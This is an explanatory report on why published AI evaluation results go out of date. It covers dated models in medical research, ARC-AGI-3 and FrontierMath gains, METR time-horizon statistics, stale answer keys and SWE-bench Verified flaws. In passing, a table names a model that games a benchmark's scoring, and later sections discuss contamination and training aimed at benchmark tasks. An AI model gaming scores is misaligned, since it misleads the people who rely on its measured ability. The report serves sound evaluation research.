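Medical research has the most detailed measurements. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* covers 11,628 records from PubMed, the main index of medical literature, and reports model ages for the 5,775 where one could be calculated. The average age rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter of 2026.

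Some of that rise would happen whatever researchers did, because a model family gets one quarter older every quarter once its developer stops updating it. To see whether researchers were switching to newer models, the study calculated how old the tested models would have been, on average, if researchers had kept testing the 2023 mix of model families. The average age would have reached 10.92 quarters by mid-2026, well above the actual 6.08.

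With the 2023 mix of models, average age would have risen by 0.753 quarters per quarter. It actually rose by 0.329, so switching to newer models cancelled about 56% of the ageing (1 − 0.329/0.753, with a 95% confidence interval from 50% to 65%). The ECI audit is consistent with this. The gap there widened at about a third of the frontier's pace, so researchers in other fields are also moving to better models, but too slowly to keep up.

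Randomised trials were the most dated kind of original research in the medical study. The median trial tested a model that was 21 months old, while the median preprint tested one that was three months old. The study attributes the gap to the choice of model, not to how long trials take. It found that 62% of trials tested a model family that developers had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among papers on families still being updated, trials were no more dated than other designs.

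That argument is weaker than it looks. The study dates each model by the latest release in its family at the time of publication. A trial that tested the original GPT-4 in 2023 and appeared two years later is therefore treated as if it had tested a much newer GPT-4. For families still in development, the measure can't show how long a trial took, so it would find little difference between trials and preprints even if trials took years longer. Only 22 trials tested such a family. A slow trial may also have started with a current model that its developer stopped updating before the results came out. Model choice may well matter, but these data don't rule out slow research as a cause.

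The overall ages agree well with another medical study, by Kim, Landman and Sundaram (2026) in the *Journal of Endourology*. Gabashvili reports that they examined 5,343 medical papers that named a specific generative AI model. The newest model in each paper had a median age of 14.2 months and a mean of 15.7, and 94% of papers covered models that had newer releases available. For the 1,426 health-related publications in Gabashvili's own collection, the median was also 14.2 months and the mean was 16.0. The two collections probably share some papers, so the agreement is a good check on the method but not fully independent confirmation.

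### When an older model is the right one to test

None of these studies shows that dated papers reach wrong conclusions. Gringras and Salahshoor say explicitly that a paper's distance from the frontier doesn't measure how wrong it is, and one of their tests supports this. If old models were making the literature too pessimistic, we might expect papers with negative conclusions to have larger gaps than papers with positive ones. They found no clear difference. The estimate was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, with a confidence interval that included zero. However, the test compares different papers on different tasks, so a particular negative result might still reverse with a newer model.

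Whether an old result matters also depends on what the paper concludes. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) distinguishes how old a model is from whether a claim is still current. Of the 40 hand-picked papers it audited, 35 included a superseded model family, but it doesn't treat all of their conclusions as equally dated. The next release may make "Language models can't read contracts" false, while "GPT-4o misread 30% of these contracts in May 2025" stays true however many models come out afterwards.

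Many people also keep using older models. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked 62 language models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them, counting only papers that used the model as a research tool. Across the whole sample, use peaked about three and a half years after release. A scientist deciding whether to trust those papers needs evidence about the models used in them, which a test of this month's best model won't provide.

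That period is getting shorter. Trišović found that with each later release year, the time to peak use was 27% shorter and the lifespan, meaning the time a model's use stays above half its peak, was 23% shorter. Models from 2019 peaked after about four years and models from 2022 after two. A fifteen-month publication delay therefore takes up a larger share of a recent model's useful life than of an older model's. The estimates for the newest models are less certain because the data end in 2025, too early to show a late peak for a model from 2023.

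Cost also matters. A hospital that sends thousands of letters a day through a cheap model needs to know how that model performs, even if a better one exists at twenty times the price. Gringras and Salahshoor planned to measure the gap against affordable models, meaning those that cost at most ten times as much as the cheapest basic model available at the time. They lacked the historical prices, so nobody knows how much of the 10.45-point gap would remain.

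A paper can help users of an older model only if it identifies that model. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* reports that only half of the 58 randomised trials that named a model family gave a version, access date or similar detail in the title or abstract, compared with 83% of studies that tested models against each other. Some of the trials that left these details out of the abstract may give the version in their methods sections, but a doctor who reads only the abstract can't tell whether the result applies to the model used on their ward.

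## Judging what newer models have overturned

A newer model can overturn some of an old paper's claims but not others. People could make five different claims based on the single run that scored 70% on the contract benchmark.

| Claim | What a newer model can do to it | What else could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| "This model scored 70%" | Nothing | A scoring mistake or faulty questions |
| "AI can answer most of these questions" | Only add support | Leaked answers, or a model that gamed the scoring |
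| "AI can't read contracts reliably" | Overturn it by reading them reliably | A better prompt or scaffold for the same old model |
| "This model is the best at reading contracts" | Overturn it by scoring higher | A late result for an older rival |
| "Scores rise by 10 points a year" | Shift the estimate | A different choice of dates, models or tasks |

Any of these claims stays accurate for longer if it includes a date, and METR (2026) did this well with Claude Mythos 5.2. When it published its observations on 9 November, it told readers that they dated from 23 September and referred them to a fuller assessment it had since finished.

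Even a plain score can change after publication for reasons other than newer models. In February, akimakimov (2026) recorded an actual time horizon of 14.5 hours for the latest record in *AGI Progress Journal*. METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements on 3 March, and two days later Cotra gave the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours.

### Why successes last and failures expire

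One genuine example is enough to show that AI can do a task, and later results can't change that. Showing that AI can't do it would require testing every model and every way of running it, which nobody can do. A single counterexample, possibly from a model that already exists, is enough to overturn the claim that AI can't do the task.

Failures are also weak evidence when there are few attempts, such as METR's six per task. If a model succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, all six fail with probability (1 − p)⁶. That is still 5% when p is 39%, so six failures can't rule out a model that succeeds more than a third of the time. Thirty failures in a row would lower that 39% to about 10%.

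One success shows that p is above zero but not that it is high. *Hurtling through 2026*, a review of AI forecasts, reports that Claude Opus 4.7 beat the video game Pokémon Red for the first time in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps over several months. This showed that the model could finish the game, but it was weak evidence that AI plays Pokémon well. In June, Claude Fable beat a related game, Pokémon FireRed, in about 50 hours of play. A claim of success therefore remains valid only for the reliability, time and cost that someone has demonstrated.

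### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by exploring. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. A reader that spring could reasonably have concluded that AI could not learn a new game in this way.

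The conclusion held for less than six months. ARC Prize published the September results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and also verified the November results.

| Date | Model | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Frontier models at launch | Under 1% | No result |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

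With the standard scaffold, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted scaffold preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. The scaffold (also called a "harness") clearly accounts for the 37-point difference between the two September scores, but the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. According to ARC Prize, the adapted scaffold keeps the model's own reasoning available and doesn't supply solutions, so the model still had to work out the games.

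GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort with the standard scaffold. Someone who ran only that test might have written that the best AI still fails at most of the benchmark, and ARC Prize's other runs would have contradicted that claim the same day. The medium-effort run also cost more, at about $48,000 compared with $26,000 at maximum effort, because the model needed fewer actions when it reasoned for longer.

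Whether the November scores overturn a claim depends on its wording. The claim that AI can't solve ARC-AGI-3 is false, but the claim that AI can't match people on it with only its own notes to rely on still had much more support, since GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under those conditions. Even there the comparison with people is complicated, because GPT-6 Astra with the adapted scaffold had already used fewer actions than the median human tester on most levels (96% overall, according to ARC Prize).

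*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs, a team outside OpenAI, won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that can run offline. The competition is separate from ARC Prize's tests of commercial models, so 72.56% and 70.3% aren't directly comparable. But a second group reached a high score with its own system, so the September result is less likely to have been a peculiarity of one company's software.

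None of this shows how well the models do on other tasks. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but not proof of artificial general intelligence, and expects plenty of problems on open-ended real-world tasks. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports both the newer model's perfect score and user complaints about it.

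### FrontierMath and its forecasts

A similar claim about FrontierMath went out of date over a longer period. In late 2024, the best models solved about 2% of its problems. OpenAI's o3 preview raised that to about a quarter that December, under the settings already described. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports an actual result of 40.7% for the end of 2025, compared with a survey's median forecast of 40%.

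Forecasts for 2026 were less accurate. The writer Benjamin Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year. In his October 2026 review, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, he reported that they had reached 94% by September. If his forecast and Epoch AI's survey refer to the same part of the benchmark, models had passed 32% a full year early.

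Errors in FrontierMath's first version may account for some of the later rise, since a model that solves a problem correctly still loses the point if the answer key is wrong. If models could earn no points on the flawed problems, which made up 43% of the lower three tiers, a perfect model would have scored 57%, and a model that scored 40.7% would have solved about 71% of the sound problems. On that extreme assumption, corrections could explain more than half of the rise from 40.7% to 94%, but not the rise from 2%.

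The original 2% score on FrontierMath no longer supports a paper's claim that "AI can't do advanced mathematics." The 94% score is also limited evidence of mathematical ability, because FrontierMath contains only problems whose answers a computer can check, while mathematicians also choose questions and judge which results matter.

### When a success doesn't last

A successful result can overstate a model's ability if the model saw the answers during training. Suppose the contract group discovers that 100 of its 500 questions were on a public website with their answers, and that the model got all 100 right. Since it scored 70% overall, it must have answered 250 of the other 400 correctly, or 62.5%. The 70% is still an accurate record of the run, but 62.5% is a better estimate of how well the model handles contracts it hasn't seen.

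If every question had leaked, the score would provide almost no evidence about whether the model can read contracts. A newer model that does well on fresh questions would restore the claim that AI can do the task, but the old result would still be useless as support.

Models can also become unavailable. When METR introduced its new task suite in January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some needed major changes to the scaffold, and some had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. A withdrawn model still achieved its results, but nobody outside the company can test it on fresh questions to check for leaked answers, and customers can't use it. The same limits apply to the o3 preview's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, because OpenAI never sold that model with that much computing power.

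Sometimes a newer version does worse than its predecessor. The released o3 scored well below the preview, and in early 2026 akimakimov noted a regression in GPT-5.3-Codex and asked whether METR's measure and coding benchmarks were diverging. After a regression, the older result still shows that AI can do the task, but it is weaker evidence that the current version of the product can. A company that relies on a model for a particular task therefore has reason to repeat its own tests after every update, even when the new version has higher scores overall.

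### Failures that still stood in November

Some failures have persisted across several generations of models. METR's tests of two closely related models show that one of these, poor judgment in open-ended research, had changed little by the autumn of 2026. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, which immediately made those earlier results outdated. But METR also saw the model make poor choices in an open-ended research task, such as focusing on the wrong measures of success. METR thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

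In September, METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results are easy to check. METR still thought full automation of AI research and development was unlikely, though it was uncertain.

METR's update of 20 November, by Kinniment and colleagues, makes the contrast clearer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two new tests that call for judgment. In one, models designed AI evaluations, and the METR staff who scored the designs found none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

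*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result for ordinary office work. Hong gave six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

These results are much better grounds for pessimism than a test of GPT-4o mini, because the evaluators used some of the best models available. They may also hold for longer than the failures on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath did. Developers train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and works best when software can check the answer. Newsroom America points out that checking is much easier for coding and maths than for choosing a research direction, where success may be hard to define or take months to confirm. Readers therefore have reason to suspect that an old failure no longer holds if software can mark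 the task. An old failure of judgment is more likely to hold, though newer models may have overturned it too.

### How long a "best model" stays best

Claims about which model is best go out of date fastest. METR added Grok 4 to its time-horizon page on 20 July 2025 with a horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes, the longest so far. GPT-5 broke that record 17 days later, on 6 August, when METR added it with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

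Which model leads on a given date can depend on the measure. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, lists GPT-5's time horizon at 80% success as 25 minutes and the previous best as 20 minutes. o3 and Claude 4 Opus shared that previous record. Going by METR's figures in late July 2025, a person who needed 50% reliability would have picked Grok 4, while a person who needed 80% would have picked o3 or Claude 4 Opus.

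The claim "GPT-5 had the longest time horizon METR had measured by August 2025" stays true even if newer models have longer horizons. It would also stay true if a later test found a longer horizon for an older model, because it covers only what METR had measured by that date. The broader claim "GPT-5 was the best model in August 2025" is less certain, since it also covers models METR hadn't tested.

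### Why estimates of the pace keep changing

Different estimates of the rate of progress can all be right if they cover different periods. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, calculated a doubling time of about 210 days for the whole history, 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

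METR noted in its first report that progress might have sped up in 2024, but only six data points supported the idea. *METR Time Horizons*, an article on the January 2026 revision, describes the new pace as tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. The newer models made the old estimate a bad guide to 2026 without disproving it for 2019 to early 2025.

Estimates of AI progress also depend on which models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal company data. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress was steady except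 for a single jump at Claude Mythos. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

Errors in measuring how long tasks take people affect METR's time horizons more than the rate at which those horizons grow. The human completion times behind the horizons are uncertain. Fithian notes that for 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had too few valid human attempts and used an expert's figure instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

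This makes sense, because if every recorded human time were double the true one, every model's horizon would also double and the growth from one model to the next would stay the same. But an error that increases with task length would change the growth rate. For instance, METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks. They would have finished sooner than typical experts, making the newest models' horizons look too short and progress look too slow. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

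### Turning age into capability distance

A reader who knows the rate of progress can convert a capability gap into time, or the reverse. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, Gringras and Salahshoor's median gap of 10.45 points equals about 0.75 years, so the typical paper tested a model about nine months behind the best public one.

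To find how far a tested model is behind today's frontier, a reader has to add the frontier's progress since the test to the gap at the time. If that gap was the median, about 10 points, and the paper's authors ran the test 18 months ago, the frontier has since moved about 21 points, and the model is now about 31 points behind.

Epoch AI roughly equates 5 points with one doubling of the time horizon, so the 10.45-point gap is about two doublings, and the better model could handle tasks roughly four times as long. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to the four months that Newsroom America gives for METR's earlier plot.

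The nine-month figure, which is 10.45 points at 14 points a year, is only an approximation. At the same rate, the 3.52-point median for papers with a usable test date is only three months. The rate can also change. GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150 points, and Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. That is a rise of 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 a year, and at that pace 10.45 points is less than seven months of progress. Adding 14 points a year to GPT-5's score would have predicted only about 168 for November 2026.

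### GPT-5's time horizon sixteen months later

The same method can update a time horizon. If a horizon is H hours and doubles every d months, after t months it will be H × 2^(t/d). GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, or 2.28 hours, in August 2025. Sixteen months later, in December 2026, the best model's horizon would be 2.28 × 2^(16/7), or about 11 hours, if the doubling time were seven months, and about 50 hours if it were 3.6 months.

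The table applies several published doubling times to GPT-5's figure and gives the results for the date METR added Claude Opus 4.6 and for early December. The results for the first date can be checked against METR's February 2026 estimate for Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours with an interval from 5.3 to 66.

| Doubling time | Basis | February 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original long-run trend | 4.3 hours | 11 hours |
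| 135 days | 2025, as of August | 6.3 hours | 28 hours |
| 4 months | METR's earlier plot, per Newsroom America | 7 hours | 36 hours |
| 3.6 months | Tenfold a year | 8 hours | 50 hours |
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 estimate for models since 2024 | 11 hours | 101 hours |

The seven-month trend had already failed by February, when it gave a figure below METR's interval. It gives 11 hours for December, which would mean that the frontier hadn't moved in the nine months after Opus 4.6. METR's November results suggest that it had. Newsroom America reports that METR added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

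Fifty hours fits that finding much better than 11 hours does, but so do many other figures. Starting from Opus 4.6 instead of GPT-5 and doubling every four months gives about 60 hours for December. Starting from the low and high ends of Opus 4.6's interval gives 27 and 340 hours. In February, akimakimov projected the December horizon with two curves and got 53 hours from one and 283 from the other.

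An error in the starting figure also carries through every later step. If human task times were off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the 50-hour answer could be as low as 22 hours or as high as 114. GPT-5's figure is also slightly less certain because it comes from the task suite that METR replaced in January. METR's older tests couldn't check the longest projections because they became unreliable above 16 hours.

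Nothing in METR's method requires the growth to continue. Fithian points out that the statistical model estimates each AI model's horizon without using its release date. The exponential curve appears only when someone plots the horizons against time. It describes the models released so far, and a change in training methods or computing budgets could speed up or slow the growth.

Extrapolations also depend on the kind of task they started from. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons that forecasters had projected from ECI scores with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside the two companies. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is an imperfect test of the forecasts. Critics replied that the ECI may be the wrong starting point and that some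 of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, which would make the companies' horizons look too short. Even so, a factor of 33 is about five doublings, or a year and a half at one doubling every 3.6 months. A manager who wants to know whether AI can do a two-day job in their office would learn more by giving a current model ten such jobs than by reading any of the December figures in the table.

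## Checking whether the test still measures anything

An old result can mislead because newer models have come out or because the benchmark itself has stopped working. In the second case, even a new test of the best current model provides little information.

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from history to genetics, is a simple example. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the benchmark came out in 2020 and that GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Gains then slowed, and GPT-4o scored 88.7% and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly.

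Frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and the differences between them could be noise. The older scores are still useful because the gap between 43.9% and 86.4% is far too large to be noise. Before comparing two recent models, a reader should check how close both are to the highest achievable score, which may be well below 100%.

### When METR's tasks became too easy

When a model starts to solve the longest tasks in a suite, the confidence interval around its time horizon widens. Time horizons have no upper limit, so they don't bunch up near a maximum. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 revision of the task suite, raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But in its progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the new suite as nearly saturated.

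In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. In the same update, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks are that long.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval ÷ bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | 4.1 |
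| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |

The first three rows date from January, before METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, but the correction was small compared with these intervals.

The upper ends of the last two intervals, 55 and 66 hours, are a warning sign. The longest tasks in the suite take people about 30 hours, so no test result directly supports horizons that long. Those figures come from extending a fitted curve beyond the data.

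The last two intervals also overlap almost completely, so on their own they are weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6. A direct comparison is somewhat more precise, because models tend to do well or badly on the same tasks. Even so, METR warned in January that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

### How a single task can add hours

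METR models a model's chance of success, p, on a task that takes people t hours as:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the predicted success rate is 50%), β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same S-shaped curve that the ECI uses. To estimate h precisely, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails.

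Suppose a model solves 90% of one-hour tasks, and the only longer tasks are five that take 16 hours. A curve through those two success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 10 hours if the model solves two of the five, 30 hours if it solves three and 1,800 hours if it solves four. With four successes, the success rate falls only from 90% to 80% between one hour and 16 hours, so the curve doesn't reach 50% until tasks are far longer.

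METR's real fit is less extreme because it uses all the tasks, but it is still sensitive to individual ones. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to eight or 20 hours. The interval widens for the same reason. METR calculates it by repeatedly drawing random samples of the tasks and refitting the curve, and some samples contain very few of the long tasks that the model failed.

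Failures on easy tasks can lengthen a time horizon too. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had solved every task shorter than 15 minutes. It fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the only change was to count some failures as successes.

Failures on very short tasks make the fitted curve shallower and move its 50% crossing to longer tasks, because the curve puts the chance of success on very short tasks close to 100%. If it predicts a 99.9% chance and the model fails, that failure counts heavily against the fit, and a shallower slope reduces the penalty. Without those failures, the fitted curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

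Other reasonable curves, including one that gives every model the same slope, lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. When METR left out groups of similar tasks and predicted the results on them, the shared-slope curve did better than the curve METR publishes. Nguyen and Fithian also found this when they reanalyzed METR's tasks. The shared slope did better on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy.

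The human completion times are also least certain for the longest tasks, where they matter most. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. By its own analysis, 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest listed times are more likely to be overestimates. One attempt to correct for this lowered the best models' time horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

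ErnestScribbler found an effect in the opposite direction. METR leaves out failed human attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. When ErnestScribbler took those attempts into account, the time horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

Longer tasks would help stabilise the curve, but they are expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. That is a lot for an organisation that already skips some models because of limited capacity. However, Newsroom America reports that METR's November update included much longer tasks.

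### When the test changes

Results from two versions of a benchmark generally don't belong on the same chart. In its January revision, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, updated 53 and switched testing software. It re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and some changed a lot.

| Model | Horizon on old suite | Horizon on new suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
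| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Grok 4 | 109 minutes | Not re-estimated | |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as GPT-4's on the old suite and 59 times as long on the new one. A chart that combined the old GPT-4 figure with the new GPT-5 figure would show a 25-fold increase, which neither suite supports.

Mixing versions can also put models in the wrong order. Grok 4 was ahead of o3 on the old suite, by 109 minutes to 94. If someone updated o3's figure to 121 minutes and left Grok 4's alone, o3 would appear to be ahead.

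The fix is to rerun the old models on the new tasks, but nobody outside the developer can rerun a withdrawn model. METR tested o1-preview and one version of GPT-4 on the new tasks before OpenAI retired the models, and had to use the old testing software for both. The software can also affect the results. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with the new, although random variation may explain part of the difference.

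METR mixed versions in its long-term trend, keeping the old suite's figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and using the new suite's for later models. The doubling time was 196 days with or without this mixing. Mixing does little harm there because horizons rose from seconds to hours, and a 50% error in one of them is small by comparison. The version matters more over shorter periods. For models since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one, although the two calculations used slightly different sets of models.

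The correction of 3 March was easier to apply because METR already had a record of each success and failure and could recalculate the horizons of withdrawn models without running them again. Its software had been penalising steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow and lengthened the strongest models' horizons. Removing the penalty lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Figures copied before 3 March, such as the 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, need replacing.

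METR labels its versions, but a benchmark can also change while keeping its name. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that its results cover only 484 of the benchmark's 500 problems and that Epoch made major improvements to the scaffold in February 2026. A model that solves 80% of the 484 could score anywhere from 77% to 81% on the full set, depending on the other 16. The new scaffold could make a bigger difference, so a higher score in March 2026 than in January may not mean the newer model is better.

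### Answers that are no longer correct

The answer key can also go out of date. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, includes a question about which country has the most people, and its key lists China. The correct answer is now India, so a model that answers "India" is marked wrong.

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined time-sensitive questions, meaning those whose answers can change, in five popular tests of factual knowledge. They used web searches from July 2025 to find the current answers and compared these with the answer keys and with the replies of eight fairly small models. Their three measures cover only time-sensitive questions.

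Suppose a benchmark has 100 time-sensitive questions and its answer key is out of date on 30 of them. A model gives the current answer to 50 questions, including 20 of those 30, and gives the old answer to the remaining 10 of the 30.

| Measure | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset drift score | Share of questions where the key no longer matches the facts | 30% |
| Evaluation misleading rate | Share where the model gives the current answer but the key has a different one | 20% |
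| Temporal alignment gap | Share of replies that match current facts, minus the share that match the key | 50% − 40% = 10 points |

The published drift scores range from 24.19% for the benchmark Natural Questions to 63.78% for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. Misleading rates range from about 8% to 24%. Seventy percent of the alignment gaps are positive, so the models' replies usually matched the current facts better than they matched the answer key.

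The BoolQ drift score of 63.78% is probably wrong, because it conflicts with other figures in the paper. GPT-4o mini gave the current answer to 77.78% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. That answer differed from the answer key on 17.11% of the questions (the misleading rate) and matched it on 60.67%, so no more than about 39% of the key can be outdated. The BoolQ score and another benchmark's drift score of 24.19% also appear in the paper as Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on the same two benchmarks, which suggests a copying error. The drift scores for the other three benchmarks are between 28% and 37%.

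Even those scores may be somewhat too high or too low. When people checked a sample of the web search results, about a tenth were inaccurate.

The effect on a benchmark's total score is also much smaller than these percentages, because only some questions are time-sensitive: 2.22% in TriviaQA and 19.58% in TruthfulQA. GPT-4o mini's misleading rates of 19.92% and 23.13% therefore lower its score by about 0.4 points on TriviaQA and 4.5 on TruthfulQA. An error of 4.5 points could easily reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores.

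Jiang and colleagues suggest that newer models are more vulnerable because they give up-to-date answers more often. But GPT-4o mini, which had the highest misleading rate on four of the five benchmarks, came out two months before four of the other models, so how much a model knows may matter more than its release date.

### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

Coding benchmarks have a similar weakness, because a faulty test can reject a working program. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had created. The benchmark uses hidden tests to check whether a model has fixed each software issue. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems.

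OpenAI picked 138 problems that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions over implementation details. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.

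The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 struggled with, not to all 500. It amounts to 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could fairly solve any of them, the highest score a model could fairly get would be 83.6%, less than three points above the record.

Some models solved problems of this kind. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required an option that the description didn't explicitly call for. The model's reasoning included the fact that Django, the software it was fixing, had added that option around version 4.1. The model seems to have learned this in training.

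### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated for a model that saw its questions or answers during training. To look for contamination in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, over 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

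OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve SWE-bench Verified problems they had seen, but it didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. It recommended using SWE-bench Pro instead, where the same method found fewer and milder cases of contamination. Epoch AI also labels SWE-bench Verified as flawed.

Newer models are more likely to have trained on a benchmark's questions. A model can't have trained on questions written after its training ended, but later models may train on web pages that contain the questions, the solutions and years of discussion. Part of the rise in scores from one generation to the next may therefore come from this exposure. SWE-bench is a partial exception because its problems come from public software projects. The fixes were online before the benchmark existed, so even older models may have trained on some of them.

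Fresh questions can help separate memory from ability. Suppose a new model scores 85% on the contract benchmark, 15 points more than the original model. The group writes another 500 questions and runs both models on them. If the original model scores 70% again while the new one drops to 76%, the new questions are probably about as hard as the old ones, and much of the 15-point gain probably came from exposure to the old questions. Without rerunning the original model, the group couldn't tell whether the new model's score dropped because the new questions were harder.

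METR also checked its own suite, about 15% of which is public. Using only the private tasks reduced the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most models' horizons changed by no more than 10%. Nearly all the difference came from a few public tasks about optimising software, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at, and METR thinks the drop mostly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a horizon. Contamination could also cause such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised the few responsible.

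Keeping tasks private also can't stop developers from training on similar ones. *How to game the METR plot*, a forum post about an earlier stage of the trend, points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, and OpenAI had openly targeted those skills. A model trained this way does get better at such tasks, but its longer time horizon is poor evidence that it has improved at work its developer didn't target.

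## Why independent evaluators leave runs unpublished

METR and Epoch AI both publish results for only some of the models they could test. If METR has no published figure for a model, it may not have tested the model, may still be checking the results, or may have decided that the results don't support a figure. Outsiders usually can't tell which of these happened, and only the last two involve unpublished runs.

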